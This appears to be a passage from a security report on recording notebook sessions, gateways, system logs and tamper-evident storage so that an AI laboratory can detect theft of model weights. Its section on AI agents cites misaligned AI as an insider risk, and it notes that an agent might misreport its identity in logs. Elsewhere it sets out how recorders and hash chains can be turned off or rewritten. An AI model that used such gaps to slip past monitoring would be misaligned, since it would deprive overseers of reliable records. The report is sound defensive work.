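An experiment with programmers suggests that saved notebooks omit most of the runs made in ordinary work. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (Titov, Grotov and colleagues, 2025) recorded 20 people creating 2,655 cells and running them 9,207 times. Even if nobody had deleted a cell, the saved notebooks would have shown only the latest run of each, omitting the other 6,552 runs (71 per cent). Many of those were probably near-repeats, since participants changed only about 13 per cent of a cell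 on average when they edited and re-ran it, but an investigator couldn't tell from the saved notebook whether the missing runs were near-repeats.

Re-running the saved notebook may not reproduce what the user saw either, because a cell's result depends on what ran before it. Macke and colleagues give an example in which a user defines a function in one cell, stores it in a table of functions in a second, and applies the table to some data in a third. The user then fixes a mistake in the function and re-runs the first and third cells but forgets the second. The table still holds the old function, so the results are still wrong even though all the code on the screen is correct. Someone who re-ran the notebook from the top would get correct results instead of the ones the user saw.

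### Recorded and replayed sessions

A program can repeat a session if it has a record of every cell run, in order. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (Zhao, Gal and Krishnan, 2024) describes DataInquirer, a logger built to study how people analyse data. It saves each cell's text before the cell runs and adds the printed output and any errors afterwards, so a crash doesn't erase the code that caused it. It collected 97 traces of people's work across four small studies. Investigators can search this kind of log for a word or a code structure, such as every library import.

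DataInquirer recreates a session's data by running the logged code again in a new notebook kernel. It doesn't save the data in the original kernel's memory, which would be impractical for a 2-terabyte model. The replay works only if the files and software are still the same. A laboratory that deletes old checkpoints couldn't replay sessions that used them, and any replay would need about as many AI chips as the original session. A replay also repeats the session's side effects, so investigators who replayed the colleague's theft on a machine with an outside connection could send out a second copy of the checkpoint.

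Titov and colleagues collected their data with a browser extension. Eleven students and nine professionals installed it, agreed to send their data to a server, and worked on a data-analysis task, a machine-learning task or both. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work. Before they could step through a notebook's history, they had to clean up the raw events, some of which arrived in the wrong order. For instance, Jupyter's event for displaying a new text cell could arrive before the event for creating it. In an investigation, the security team would have to explain such repairs to anyone who doubted the timeline.

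Their data also give a rough idea of volume. The participants ran about 90 cells an hour. At that rate, the example laboratory would run 27 million a year, or 108,000 per working day, though researchers who wait for a large model to load would probably run fewer. At a generous kilobyte of text per cell, the total would be 27 gigabytes a year, little more than 1 per cent of a single checkpoint, so the code from all 100,000 sessions would take little storage. Reading it all would be much harder, and Databricks considers manual review impractical at just thousands of commands a day. Databricks sells automated analysis and so has an interest in this claim, but the laboratory's estimated volume also suggests that manual review would be impractical there.

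Macke and colleagues studied the largest number of sessions, replaying 666 real ones from execution logs they found on GitHub. Their software flagged 117, or about 18 per cent, as containing a possible forgotten-cell error. In those sessions, the code on the screen may not have matched what the notebook kernel held.

All three studies covered ordinary programming, and none tested whether investigators could recognise misconduct in the logs. But they show that recording and replaying notebook sessions is feasible, at least with cooperative users and modest amounts of data.

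### Code that runs outside the cell

A complete log of cells still leaves out code that the researcher keeps elsewhere. Suppose that she has moved her layer comparison into a file called layer_tools.py, as programmers often do with code they expect to use again. Her notebook now needs only two lines:

```
from layer_tools import compare_layers
compare_layers(checkpoint)
```

The proxy's log shows these lines, when she ran them, and that they finished half an hour later without an error. It doesn't contain the 200 lines in the file, so an investigator can't tell from the log whether the function read two layers or the whole checkpoint, or whether it saved anything.

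The laboratory's code repository may hold the file but not the version that ran. Titov and colleagues cite an older study of ordinary programming in which 37 per cent of changes never reached version control. Python also normally keeps using the version of a file that it loaded first, even if the file has changed since. A laboratory could deal with both problems by keeping researchers' code on storage that saves a timestamped copy of every version. The investigator would then look up the version of layer_tools.py that existed when the notebook kernel imported it.

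That would show what the function was written to do. The investigator would need the storage system's record of reads and the network's record of transfers to see what it actually did. Line-by-line tracing in a modified notebook kernel could follow the function's Python code, but much of the heavy work on a model happens in compiled libraries that Python tracing doesn't cover.

Other evidence never appears in the notebook kernel's messages. Jupyter offers a terminal where users type commands to the operating system, but Jupyter's default log shows requests about terminals and not the commands typed in them. The operating system's records or a screen recording can capture those commands. If a cell starts another program, the code log shows the command that started it, and the operating system's records show which files the program then opened. However, in tests of tools that trace operating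 system activity, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that the only efficient tool that lost no events did not link them into a connected history.

When a researcher submits a job to run overnight on other machines, the evidence is in the job scheduler's log and the submitted script. The notebook session may end hours before the job first reads a checkpoint, so the investigator will need the job's ID to connect the job to the session.

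## Recording the session around the notebook

A laboratory has to record the session from outside the notebook to capture what a log of notebook cells leaves out. Companies often do this with a privileged access management (PAM) gateway, a server between staff and sensitive systems. The gateway grants staff access for a limited time, connects them to the system and can record what passes through.

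### From request to disconnection

Suppose the example laboratory puts its notebook servers behind a gateway. The researcher first asks for access to the newest checkpoint and gives a reason. Teleport's *Just-in-Time Access Requests* describes a system in which administrators decide how many people must approve a request, and nobody can approve their own. Administrators can also have the software approve requests automatically, which keeps a record of the stated reason but means no second person reviews the request.

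GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow* describes how the software company uses this system. An approver, usually the employee's manager, checks that the request links to a written explanation of why the employee needs access now and what they will do with it. Approval lasts 12 hours and covers several sessions. Managers can approve read-only access to live systems, but specialist engineers generally have to approve permission to change them. A laboratory shouldn't treat read-only access to its checkpoints as less risky, because a thief only needs to read them.

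If each of the 200 researchers needed one approval a day from two people, the approvers would make 400 decisions a day. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work. People with that many requests would probably approve nearly all of them, so routine approvals may be most useful for producing a written reason that investigators can later compare with what the researcher did.

After approval, the gateway makes the connection, using a temporary credential or one that it keeps in a vault. Franklin County, Ohio's *Privileged Session Manager (PSM)*, a guide to CyberArk's software, describes how an outside contractor clicks a Connect button in a web portal to open a remote desktop with the privileged account's credentials. Idira describes a similar arrangement for a web application, in which the gateway starts an isolated Chrome browser, fetches the password, logs in and records the session.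 The user never sees the password, so they can't reuse it elsewhere.

Gateways differ in where they record sessions. SSH is the usual way to type commands on a remote server over an encrypted connection. Teleport records SSH sessions on the destination server by default, because the encryption keeps the gateway from reading the traffic. Administrators can have the gateway decrypt and record the traffic instead. Teleport's developers consider this less secure, because an attacker with physical access to the gateway could see the decrypted sessions and users' keys. A logging proxy for notebook code has the same weakness, because an intruder could watch everyone's sessions from it.

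A recorder can also fail partway through a session. In its synchronous mode, Teleport sends each event to a central service as it happens and ends the session if it can't record one. In its asynchronous mode, it writes to a local disk and uploads the recording afterwards. The session can then continue during an outage, but the file is easier to alter or lose before the upload. HashiCorp's *Session recording* describes a mixture of the two in its Boundary gateway, which cancels a session if none of its recording machines can reach long-term storage but keeps the recording on a local disk until the session ends. For protected checkpoints, the synchronous mode is probably worth the occasional interruption.

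Boundary ends every session's connection after a fixed time limit, but the notebook kernel normally keeps running when the browser disconnects, with the model still in memory. When an approval expires, the laboratory therefore also has to shut down the kernel or accept that the work will continue unattended.

### Notebooks in a browser

Terminal recorders capture the text that a server sends to the user's terminal window, so they have nothing to capture when a researcher works in a browser. For web applications, Teleport records only a stream of requests, grouped into five-minute chunks. Like Jupyter's own server log, this recording could show that the researcher opened her notebook but not what code she ran.

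Boundary records only SSH and remote desktop sessions. Researchers sometimes reach a notebook by forwarding its web traffic through an SSH connection. In that case, Boundary stores the raw data but does not turn it into a replay. An investigator would have to reconstruct the cells from the raw file, and could do so only if Jupyter had not encrypted them separately.

One solution is to run the browser on the gateway and record its screen, as Idira does. Another is to take screenshots at chosen moments. CyberArk's *Secure Web Sessions* describes a recorder that takes a screenshot whenever the user clicks the mouse or presses Enter or Tab, and lets reviewers search the accompanying data. Jupyter users usually run a cell by pressing Shift+Enter, so this recorder might take a screenshot of every run. It would probably also take one for every new line of code, and a screenshot taken when a cell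 starts would not show the result.

### Keystrokes, screens and system events

Investigators can search both keystroke logs and terminal text, for example to find a checkpoint's name across a year of sessions. A keystroke log records what a researcher typed, including passwords, but not code that the researcher pasted or an AI agent wrote. Terminal text records what the server displayed, so Teleport's terminal recordings typically contain no passwords. When a researcher runs a script, the recordings contain the script's output but not the commands inside it.

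Screen video is the best evidence of what the researcher saw. If she displays a table of training settings, the code log may contain only the command that displayed it, while the video shows the settings, which could be all a thief wants. Video can't show whether she wrote them down, or what a program did without displaying anything. It is also hard to search. According to IBM's *Advanced session recording agent installation*, the company's recorder makes videos by default, and administrators can add searchable records of keystrokes and program activity. Adding these records for remote desktops requires extra software on the target server. Citrix warns in *Session Recording 2603* that it did not design its screen recorder to collect evidence for legal proceedings, and suggests combining it with other techniques.

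Records from the operating-system kernel show which programs ran and which files and network addresses they used. On Linux, they can come from auditd, the standard audit service, or from eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* gives a sample event that records a program's start, with the time, the user, the session and the process that launched it. A second event records the network address the program connected to. Such records are searchable and cover the programs that a script starts. By default, however, Teleport records commands and network connections but not disk activity, so a laboratory that kept the defaults would have no Teleport record of which program opened a checkpoint.

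These events also don't record changes a program makes to its own memory. When the researcher loads a checkpoint, the operating system can log that Python opened the file, but it can't log that she then overwrote layer 40 in memory, because that change doesn't go through the operating system. This is why auditd would not have helped the administrator in *Implementing Audit Logging?*, who wanted to log Python commands such as a query on a table of data. The person who suggested auditd had also never got it working properly in a container, an isolated environment in which many notebook servers run.

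Teleport ties its events to SSH sessions and warns that commands run by background services may fall outside those sessions. JupyterHub is a background service, so a laboratory would have to test whether such a tool covers the notebook servers JupyterHub starts, or else monitor the whole machine.

The storage system that holds the checkpoints can log each read, with the account, file, volume and time. These logs are easy to search, and researchers have no reason to administer the machines that write them. They show that data was sent to a particular server, but not what a program did with it there, and they don't include later reads of a copy already on that server. If the system logged every 4-megabyte request, loading one 2-terabyte checkpoint would produce 500,000 lines, or 100 megabytes at 200 bytes a line. A running total for each file would take far less space and still show that the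 account had read the whole model.

### A year of recordings

Video takes up the most space. At an assumed 0.5 megabits per second, a three-hour session takes 675 megabytes. The example laboratory's 100,000 sessions a year take 67.5 terabytes, about as much as 34 checkpoints.

Suppliers' figures suggest this assumption is reasonable but could be far off for some kinds of work. Broadcom's *Sizing recommendations for PAM session recording storage file system* gives rough rates for different types of session and reports tests in which staff recorded about three minutes of activity. SSH Communications Security's *Session Recording and Playback* estimates about 100 megabytes an hour for administrative work on a remote desktop and several gigabytes an hour for full-screen video. The table applies these rates to the laboratory's sessions.

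| Type of recording | Megabytes per minute | Per session | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal text (Broadcom) | 0.005 | 0.9 MB | 90 GB |
| Terminal text (HashiCorp) | 0.02 | 3.6 MB | 360 GB |
| Remote desktop (Broadcom) | 0.5 | 90 MB | 9 TB |
| Web portal (Broadcom) | 1 | 180 MB | 18 TB |
| Reading Wikipedia on a large screen (Broadcom test) | 1.2 | 216 MB | 21.6 TB |
| Remote desktop (SSH Communications Security) | 1.7 | 300 MB | 30 TB |
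| Video at the assumed 0.5 Mbit/s | 3.75 | 675 MB | 67.5 TB |
| Scrolling through photographs on a large screen (Broadcom test) | 75 | 13.5 GB | 1,350 TB |

A notebook is mostly static text with an occasional plot, so real sessions would probably be closer to the Wikipedia test than to the photographs. A laboratory that routinely stores 2-terabyte files should be able to afford storage for even 67.5 terabytes.

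Recordings of raw traffic also grow with the amount of data transferred. Boundary captures all data passing between the user and the server, so sending 50 megabytes produces a recording of about 50.1 megabytes. If somebody copied the checkpoint through this gateway, the recording would contain 2 terabytes of model weights and need the same protection as the original.

### NERSC's instrumented SSH

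The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs supercomputers for the US Department of Energy, has recorded its users' sessions for well over a decade. Its roughly 4,000 users worked mainly through SSH, whose encryption hid their activity from the centre's network monitors. The SSH program on each server has to decrypt a session to run it, so NERSC modified that program to record the user's keystrokes, the server's replies and details of each login (Campbell, *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation*, 2011). By 2011, the modified version was running on about 350 machines that together handled 52,000 logins a day.

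The program on each server records events without evaluating them and sends them over an encrypted link to a central machine, where an intrusion detection system called Bro (now Zeek) applies NERSC's rules. Some rules raise an alarm at a single string, such as the signature of a known attack tool. Others look for several commands that mean little individually but are suspicious together. Because the rules are separate from the recording, NERSC can add one without changing anything on the servers and test it on old logs.

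NERSC also limited how much it captured. After each user input, the program keeps at most 15 lines or 64 kilobytes of the server's reply, and it stops copying some kinds of traffic that look like binary files. If the analysis system fails, NERSC, like Datalayer, would rather lose security data than interrupt its users.

The system helped NERSC identify about three dozen stolen accounts. In one case, an intruder downloaded an attack program, ran it without success and deleted it, but the log kept the commands and the program's output. In another, two intruders shared a login and typed messages to each other between commands. They reached 19 machines but never gained administrator rights. Campbell could judge their skill and aims from the conversation, which a list of logins would not have contained.

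Campbell calls this evidence anecdotal because NERSC had no control group. Nobody knows how many stolen accounts the system missed, or how many NERSC would have found without it. The effect on speed is clearer. A set of 13 remote commands took 43.03 seconds with the modified program and 42.78 seconds without it, a slowdown of about 0.6 per cent, and file copying showed no measurable difference. For text at least, recording every session need not slow researchers down noticeably.

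The cases apply less well to insiders. NERSC was looking for outsiders with stolen accounts, who were often detectable because they ran attack tools. A researcher who copies a checkpoint with the same commands she uses every day might not trigger any of NERSC's rules. NERSC's system would also have missed most notebook work, because it logged users' requests to forward other traffic through SSH but not the forwarded traffic itself.

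By 2015 the system covered 400 to 425 machines and produced 30 to 50 million log lines a day, and NERSC wanted to monitor more activity. *Looking for Ghosts in the Machine* (Campbell, 2015) explains that some activity never touches the network, and presents a prototype that adds auditd records. Campbell notes that auditd "Promotes The Fear" in many supercomputer administrators and that its raw logs are very hard for software to analyse. A student comparison at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *iSSH v. Auditd* (2012), had found similar trade-offs. Auditd tracked more than the modified SSH program, but it produced many false alarms and logs big enough to overflow their directories. The SSH program could not show whether someone had edited, moved or copied files, which is the more serious problem for detecting weight theft.

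NERSC has been open with its users about recording their sessions. It let each major group at the centre take part in the design and the code review. It still warns users that it records most of their keystrokes and everything its systems display to them, including when they connect from NERSC to another institution. It tries to filter out passwords but says the filtering isn't completely reliable.

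### People, jobs and agents

All these records need a person's name attached, but staff often share the accounts that run services. A gateway can identify each person because they log in to it individually before it opens the shared account. Teleport's sample events contain both the person's e-mail address and the generic account (ec2-user) under which the command ran.

Linux's audit records also carry a login ID that stays the same when a user switches to another account. The rules in Campbell's prototype look for changes of identity within a login session, such as an ordinary user becoming an administrator for longer than a legitimate program would need. But in one of his sample records the login ID is unset, as it normally is for programs started outside a login session. It could also be unset for notebook servers that JupyterHub launches.

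Jobs can run after the researcher's session has ended. Suppose she gets a 12-hour approval at 10:00 and submits a job at 18:00, which the scheduler starts at 02:00. By then her approval has expired and the gateway's recording has ended. If the job runs under the scheduler's service account, the storage log will show that account, rather than the researcher, reading a checkpoint. The scheduler therefore has to attach her identity, session and approval to the job and pass them to the storage system. The laboratory also has to decide whether her approval covers a job that starts after it expires.

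AI agents make attribution harder still, because an agent that works with a researcher's credential is recorded under the researcher's name. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring of AI models that have authorised access, but monitoring is of limited use if the records don't distinguish the agent from the researcher. Under Teleport's instructions, AI agents that use its command-line tools should take a credential from a file or have its Machine ID service supply one. Using a file separates the two in the records only if the credential in it belongs to the agent.

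Each action should therefore carry identifiers for both the agent and the person responsible for it. For a cell that an agent runs at the example laboratory, the record might contain:

```
time       2026-10-06 14:05:12 UTC
person     researcher-017
actor      agent-4402, started by researcher-017
model      version that the agent was running
approval   request-3318
session    gateway-90121
kernel     81daf51c
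cell run   61
process    notebook-server-12, process 25320
job        none
```

If the researcher ran the cell herself, the actor would be researcher-017 and the model field would be empty. The gateway should fill in the actor from the credential, because an agent's own software could misreport it. When approvals happen in another system, something has to copy the approval number into the session record. HashiCorp's *Just-in-time approval workflow*, for example, relies on outside tools such as Slack and ServiceNow.

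Attribution is weakest when a person and an agent share a notebook kernel, because the operating system reports the same process whoever sent the cell. Investigators can often match a file read to the cell that was running at the time if the clocks are accurate. At 90 cells an hour, the rate in the earlier experiment with programmers, a new cell starts every 40 seconds on average, so a 30-second clock error could match the read to the wrong cell. An agent may also write a function that the researcher runs an hour later, and a record that the researcher ran it doesn't establish who is to blame.

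Giving the agent its own notebook kernel and credential would separate most of its actions from the researcher's. But with a model this large, a second kernel may need a second set of AI chips to hold another copy. A laboratory might use separate kernels only for agents that work unattended, and rely on an identifier on each cell when a researcher and an agent work together.

### Which record answers which question

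An investigator cannot answer every question from a single record. For each question, the table lists the best source, a second source to compare it with, and what may remain uncertain even with both.

| Question | Main record | Compare with | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Gateway login | Door records | Whether someone else was using the account |
| Was it a person or an agent? | Credential attached to the action | Session ID of the program that sent the cell | Who wrote the code that the other one ran |
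| Which checkpoint? | Storage log, with the file's hash | Approval request | Whether the model in memory still matched the file |
| What code ran? | Logging proxy's record of cells | Operating-system events, for programs that the cells started | Contents of imported files, if nobody saved that version |
| What did the code read? | Storage log | Operating-system file events | What the program did with the data in memory |
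| What did the researcher see? | Screen video | Printed output in the code log | Whether she wrote it down |
| What left the protected environment? | Network log | Gateway's count of bytes sent and received | Contents of an encrypted transfer |
| Is the record complete? | Alerts from failed recorders | Actions that appear in one record but not in another | Actions that none of the records cover |

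## Storing recordings without losing or leaking them

Suppose the colleague steals the 2-terabyte checkpoint and investigators start work a week later. The records of his session will help them only if those records have survived unaltered. Because the recordings contain many of the same secrets as the sessions, the laboratory also has to keep them away from thieves and curious staff.

### Getting records off the researcher's machine

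By default, some recorders keep records too long on the machine where the researcher is working, which is where they are easiest to lose or alter. Red Hat's tlog, which records terminal sessions on Linux, can hold captured text in memory for up to 10 seconds before logging it, according to ManKier's copy of the *tlog-rec-session.conf* manual page. The text then goes to the system journal, which may also be in memory. If it is, a reboot erases every recording, Red Hat warns in *Configuring session recording by using the CLI*. Red Hat also considers recordings of root, the Linux administrator account, unreliable because root can turn the recorder off. A laboratory should therefore send each record to another machine immediately and give researchers no administrator rights on the servers that record them.

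Records from the operating-system kernel have a similar weak point. Many loggers queue events and write them to disk a little later, and an intruder who gains administrator rights in between could alter the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger that closes this gap. Nitro computes a cryptographic tag as each event happens, then immediately replaces the key. An intruder who arrives later can't forge a tag for an earlier event because the old key no longer exists. Schneier and Kelsey proposed this use of key erasure in 1999, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026).

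A logger can lose more evidence to overload than to tampering. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues tested Nitro, a logger they developed, against other loggers under heavy load. Nitro lost almost no events, while the others lost between 31 and 98 per cent. These were stress tests, and most notebook servers would be much less busy. The laboratory can still check for losses by numbering the events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that numbers each event with a counter that only goes up. If the storage machine receives event 4,101 and then event 4,103, event 4,102 is missing or late.

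Investigators match records from different machines by time, so all the machines should set their clocks from the same time server. The storage machine can also add its own arrival time to each record. If one server's records always seem to arrive 30 seconds after the events, while records from the other servers take one second, that server's clock is probably behind. The counter preserves the order of events on a single machine even if its clock jumps.

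### A hash chain with three entries

Once the records have arrived, a hash chain can show whether anyone has changed them. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The entries below cover the colleague's theft, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

```
entry 1   14:05   account opens checkpoint     previous 0000   hash 8f3a
entry 2   14:20   outgoing transfer starts     previous 8f3a   hash c71e
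entry 3   14:47   transfer ends, 2 TB sent     previous c71e   hash 15d9
```

A program computes the hash of entry 2 by joining the entry's text to 8f3a, the hash of entry 1, and running the result through a hash function: h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2). Suppose a storage administrator changes "outgoing" to "internal" in entry 2 to protect the colleague. The entry's hash becomes, say, 44b0, which doesn't match the c71e stored in entry 3.

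The administrator could then recompute entry 3, which would make the chain consistent again but change its final hash. Only someone who had kept 15d9 elsewhere would notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this limit in its own log. If one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, the chain can reveal accidents and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator. Removing entries from the end is also hard to detect, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Someone outside the administrator's control should therefore keep the latest hash and the number of entries.

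How often the laboratory sends out its hashes depends on how much recent history it is willing to risk. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests that a high-risk system might send one after every privileged action. The example laboratory could send its latest hash to its internal auditors every minute, and immediately after anyone opens a protected checkpoint.

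The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the example laboratory's 27 million cells a year, that is about 22 minutes of computing time and 14 gigabytes of storage. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. It can also publish hashes on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 events, so that organisations that distrust each other can check the same record. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient.

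Like a signature, a hash chain can't show that the log is complete, or that entries are accurate if an intruder controlled the machine when it wrote them.

### Storage that administrators cannot rewrite

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was deleted but can't restore it. Write-once storage prevents the loss by blocking changes and deletion until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud storage. In governance mode, staff with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock period, not even the account's root user. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the account, so the account should belong to a team whose work isn't in the recordings.

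NIST keeps other administrators out of audit functions because privileged users who are subject to audit may stop the logging or alter the records, according to its guidance in Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9*. An optional NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit information. At the example laboratory, the administrators of the research servers would have no rights on the storage system. Records of the storage administrators' actions would go to a second store run by the internal auditors. That store would also need an administrator, but one or two people with no access to checkpoints could do the job.

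Locked storage also prevents the laboratory from deleting sensitive material recorded by mistake. A researcher can change a password that ends up in a recording with a three-year lock, but if the recording contains an unreleased result, the laboratory can only guard the file until the lock expires.

### What the recordings contain

A year of recordings at the example laboratory would contain passwords, access tokens, code and unreleased results from 100,000 sessions. The people who review the recordings may not have permission to open the model.

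A central archive of screen videos also undoes some of the protection that comes from keeping projects apart, because one reviewer's stolen account might open every project. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It finds that valuable insights are often compact and can leak through something as simple as a visible screen. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where an insight is kept and how many people know all of it.

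Some valuable parts of a model are small enough to fit in a log. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a layer's activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction, for example to make it more cautious. If the layer has 16,384 activations per token, the vector has 16,384 numbers. Printed as text at eight characters a number, they take up about 130 kilobytes, which fits in one cell's output. Python's numerical libraries normally shorten a list this long when they print it, so the log would contain the complete vector only if the researcher had asked for every number. Anyone who could read the log could then copy the vector. The vector is of little use without the model, but a table of training settings could help a competitor immediately.

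A log of cells and outputs can't practically hold a whole checkpoint, although a raw recording of network traffic can. The 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 61 million times as large as the 32-kilobyte vector. Even if every cell at the laboratory printed 32 kilobytes of weights, printing the whole checkpoint would take more than two years.

### Leaks of recordings elsewhere

Okta, which provides login services to other companies, asks customers with technical problems to upload a recording of their browser's traffic, called a HAR file, so that support staff can reproduce the fault. Okta (2023) warned that these files can contain session tokens, which websites give to browsers after login. Anyone who copies a token can act as the user without knowing the password.

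From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files from 134 customers in Okta's support system. Some were HAR files, recordings of browser activity that customers had made only to get a fault fixed. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder used tokens from these files to take over the sessions of five customers. The intruder got in through a service account whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account.

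The WorkComposer leak was much larger, but its consequences are less clear. WorkComposer sells employee-monitoring software that takes regular screenshots. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million of these screenshots in cloud storage open to the internet, TechSpot reported. More than 200,000 employees use the software, so this was about 100 images per person. Cybernews found the storage on 20 February and told the company the next day, but the case stayed open until 1 April, according to BornCity. The images could include login pages and credentials, according to the Cybernews report quoted in Slashdot's *Employee Monitoring App Leaks 21 Million Screenshots In Real Time*. This doesn't establish that criminals copied any of the screenshots. If the example laboratory took one screenshot for every cell, it would collect 27 million a year, more than WorkComposer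 exposed.

Better-protected storage might have prevented both leaks. *No boundaries*, a 2017 Princeton study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, instead examined how well recording software removes secrets. It looked at seven companies' scripts for recording what visitors type and see on a website, and found them on 482 of the 50,000 most popular sites. All seven companies tried to leave out passwords by skipping password fields, but this failed when a site put the password in an ordinary text field. On at least one site, the recording company received a password even if the visitor never submitted the form.

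Displayed text was a bigger problem. The researchers tested scripts from six of the companies, and the recordings captured everything displayed on the test pages. The pharmacy chain Walgreens had worked hard to hide sensitive details by hand. On its prescription page, it hid the patient's name but not the drug's, and the recording already contained the patient's name from an earlier page.

Organisations may not know that such a recorder is running. After the study came out, two other researchers noticed one of the scripts on Gradescope, a website for marking students' work. Stanford CIS reported that the script was sending students' names, grades and instructors' comments to the recording company. One of the affected courses was Princeton's course on information security. Gradescope removed the script within hours.

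The session-recording companies may have improved their software since 2017. A laboratory would still have the same problem as Walgreens, because to redact a secret, someone has to know in advance where it will appear on the screen, and a research notebook changes all day.

### Leaving secrets out

The simplest remedy is to record less. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* explains that tlog doesn't record what users type by default, because doing so would capture every password in plain text. Investigators lose little in a terminal, because the recorded display still includes the commands. But most of what a researcher types in a notebook is code, which investigators need.

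The laboratory can instead use software that masks anything resembling a password or token. It will miss some secrets and mask some harmless text. Englehardt and colleagues consider it safer to mask everything a user enters except what is known to be harmless. That might work for a web form, but in a notebook it would hide nearly all the evidence.

Masking also makes a stolen token harder to trace, because investigators can't see whose it was. The laboratory could instead replace each secret with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that can be computed only with a secret key. Investigators could then tell that the same token appeared in two sessions, but nobody could log in with the fingerprint. The laboratory could also make the tokens themselves less useful to a thief without losing any evidence. After the breach, Okta introduced an option that makes its customers' administrators log in again if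 their network changes. A laboratory could also issue tokens that expire after an hour, so that most of those in its recordings would no longer work.

The laboratory could store only the size and a hash of printed output. The entry for the steering vector would show 130 kilobytes of text, unusual enough for a reviewer to ask about. If investigators later found a file with exactly the same text on the colleague's laptop, the hashes would match. But changing one digit would produce a different hash, and investigators could never read what the researcher saw.

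A compromise is to keep outputs of up to 2 kilobytes in full and only the size and hash of anything longer. Investigators would still have most error messages and summary figures, and no single logged output would contain a complete steering vector. The log could contain a table of training settings, though, since that may be only a few lines long.

### Divided keys and short retention

Encrypting recordings limits who can read them without removing any evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others from them. The system derives each event's key from a key for its batch, and the batch keys from a single master key, so anyone who obtains the master key can read everything.

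The example laboratory could divide the master key between its head of security and one of its lawyers, so neither could open the archive alone. This would slow urgent investigations, and losing either half could make the archive unreadable unless the laboratory kept a backup. Software that looks for theft as it happens needs readable text, so it would have to process the records before encryption.

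Deleting recordings early limits what a leak can expose. If the laboratory kept videos for 90 days instead of a year, the archive would hold about 25,000 sessions instead of 100,000. Storage is cheap enough that the laboratory would not need to delete videos to save space, though the law may also limit how long it keeps them. But an investigation that starts six months after a theft would have no video of it. If an investigation starts in time, a legal hold in AWS's system keeps the relevant files until an authorised person removes the hold.

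Deleting recordings after a short time has to be compatible with the write-once lock and the hash chain. The lock must expire on the day the laboratory plans to delete the file, because in compliance mode nobody can shorten it. Deleting entries would normally break a hash chain. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues avoids this by keeping only hashes and basic details such as the time in the chain and storing the encrypted contents separately, so the laboratory could delete the contents and still check the chain.

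The example laboratory might keep its most revealing records for the shortest time. The periods below are only illustrative:

| Record | How the laboratory stores it | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, checkpoint reads and transfers | Readable text | Security team | 3 years |
| Code of each cell | Encrypted, with secrets masked | Reviewers, for sessions assigned to them | 1 year |
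| Printed output | Encrypted; size and hash only above 2 KB | Reviewers, for sessions assigned to them | 1 year |
| Screen video | Encrypted | Investigators, with the approval of both key holders | 90 days |

Investigators who started after six months would still have the code and the transfer record, which would probably be enough to show that someone had stolen weights. They might not be able to show that someone had read a table of settings from the screen.

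### Logging who views the recordings

The laboratory also needs a record of everyone who opens a recording. Okta kept such a record, but its investigators missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because they concentrated on the type of log event created when someone opened a file through a support case. Opening a file from a separate list of files created a different type. The investigators found the downloads after a customer, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious network address. Some log entries arrived late, and Bradbury says that Okta found more stolen files once they did.

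A laboratory should open a test recording by every available route, including the player, the search tool, the storage system and the backups, and check that each leaves a log entry. It should also give reviewers only the access they need. Viewing tlog's recordings requires administrator privileges, according to Red Hat, but a reviewer with full root access could also disable recording of their own sessions on that machine.

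Recording the reviewers' screens would copy the same secrets into a second set of videos. It can also create a feedback loop. When tlog records a user who is viewing the system journal, it writes what he sees to the journal, which then displays the new text and floods the screen. Keeping a short log entry instead, with the reviewer's name, the session, the time and the reason for viewing, avoids both problems. The internal auditors could read these entries and ask a reviewer why he had opened sessions he wasn't assigned.

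## Telling checkpoint debugging from weight theft

The security team has to find any theft among 100,000 recorded sessions a year. This is hard because a thief might take many of the same steps as a researcher doing legitimate work, such as loading whole checkpoints, looping over the tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights), converting files to other formats, saving copies and moving them between machines.

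### Four ordinary tasks

A training run diverges when the model's error rate suddenly climbs. To find out when this began, a researcher at the example laboratory might load the last five checkpoints and plot the size of the weights in each layer. The storage log would record 10 terabytes of reads in one afternoon, five times the size of the model, but she would keep only a few plots.

Comparing two checkpoints means reading both in full, a total of 4 terabytes, and subtracting one from the other tensor by tensor. The result is usually a short table showing which layers changed most.

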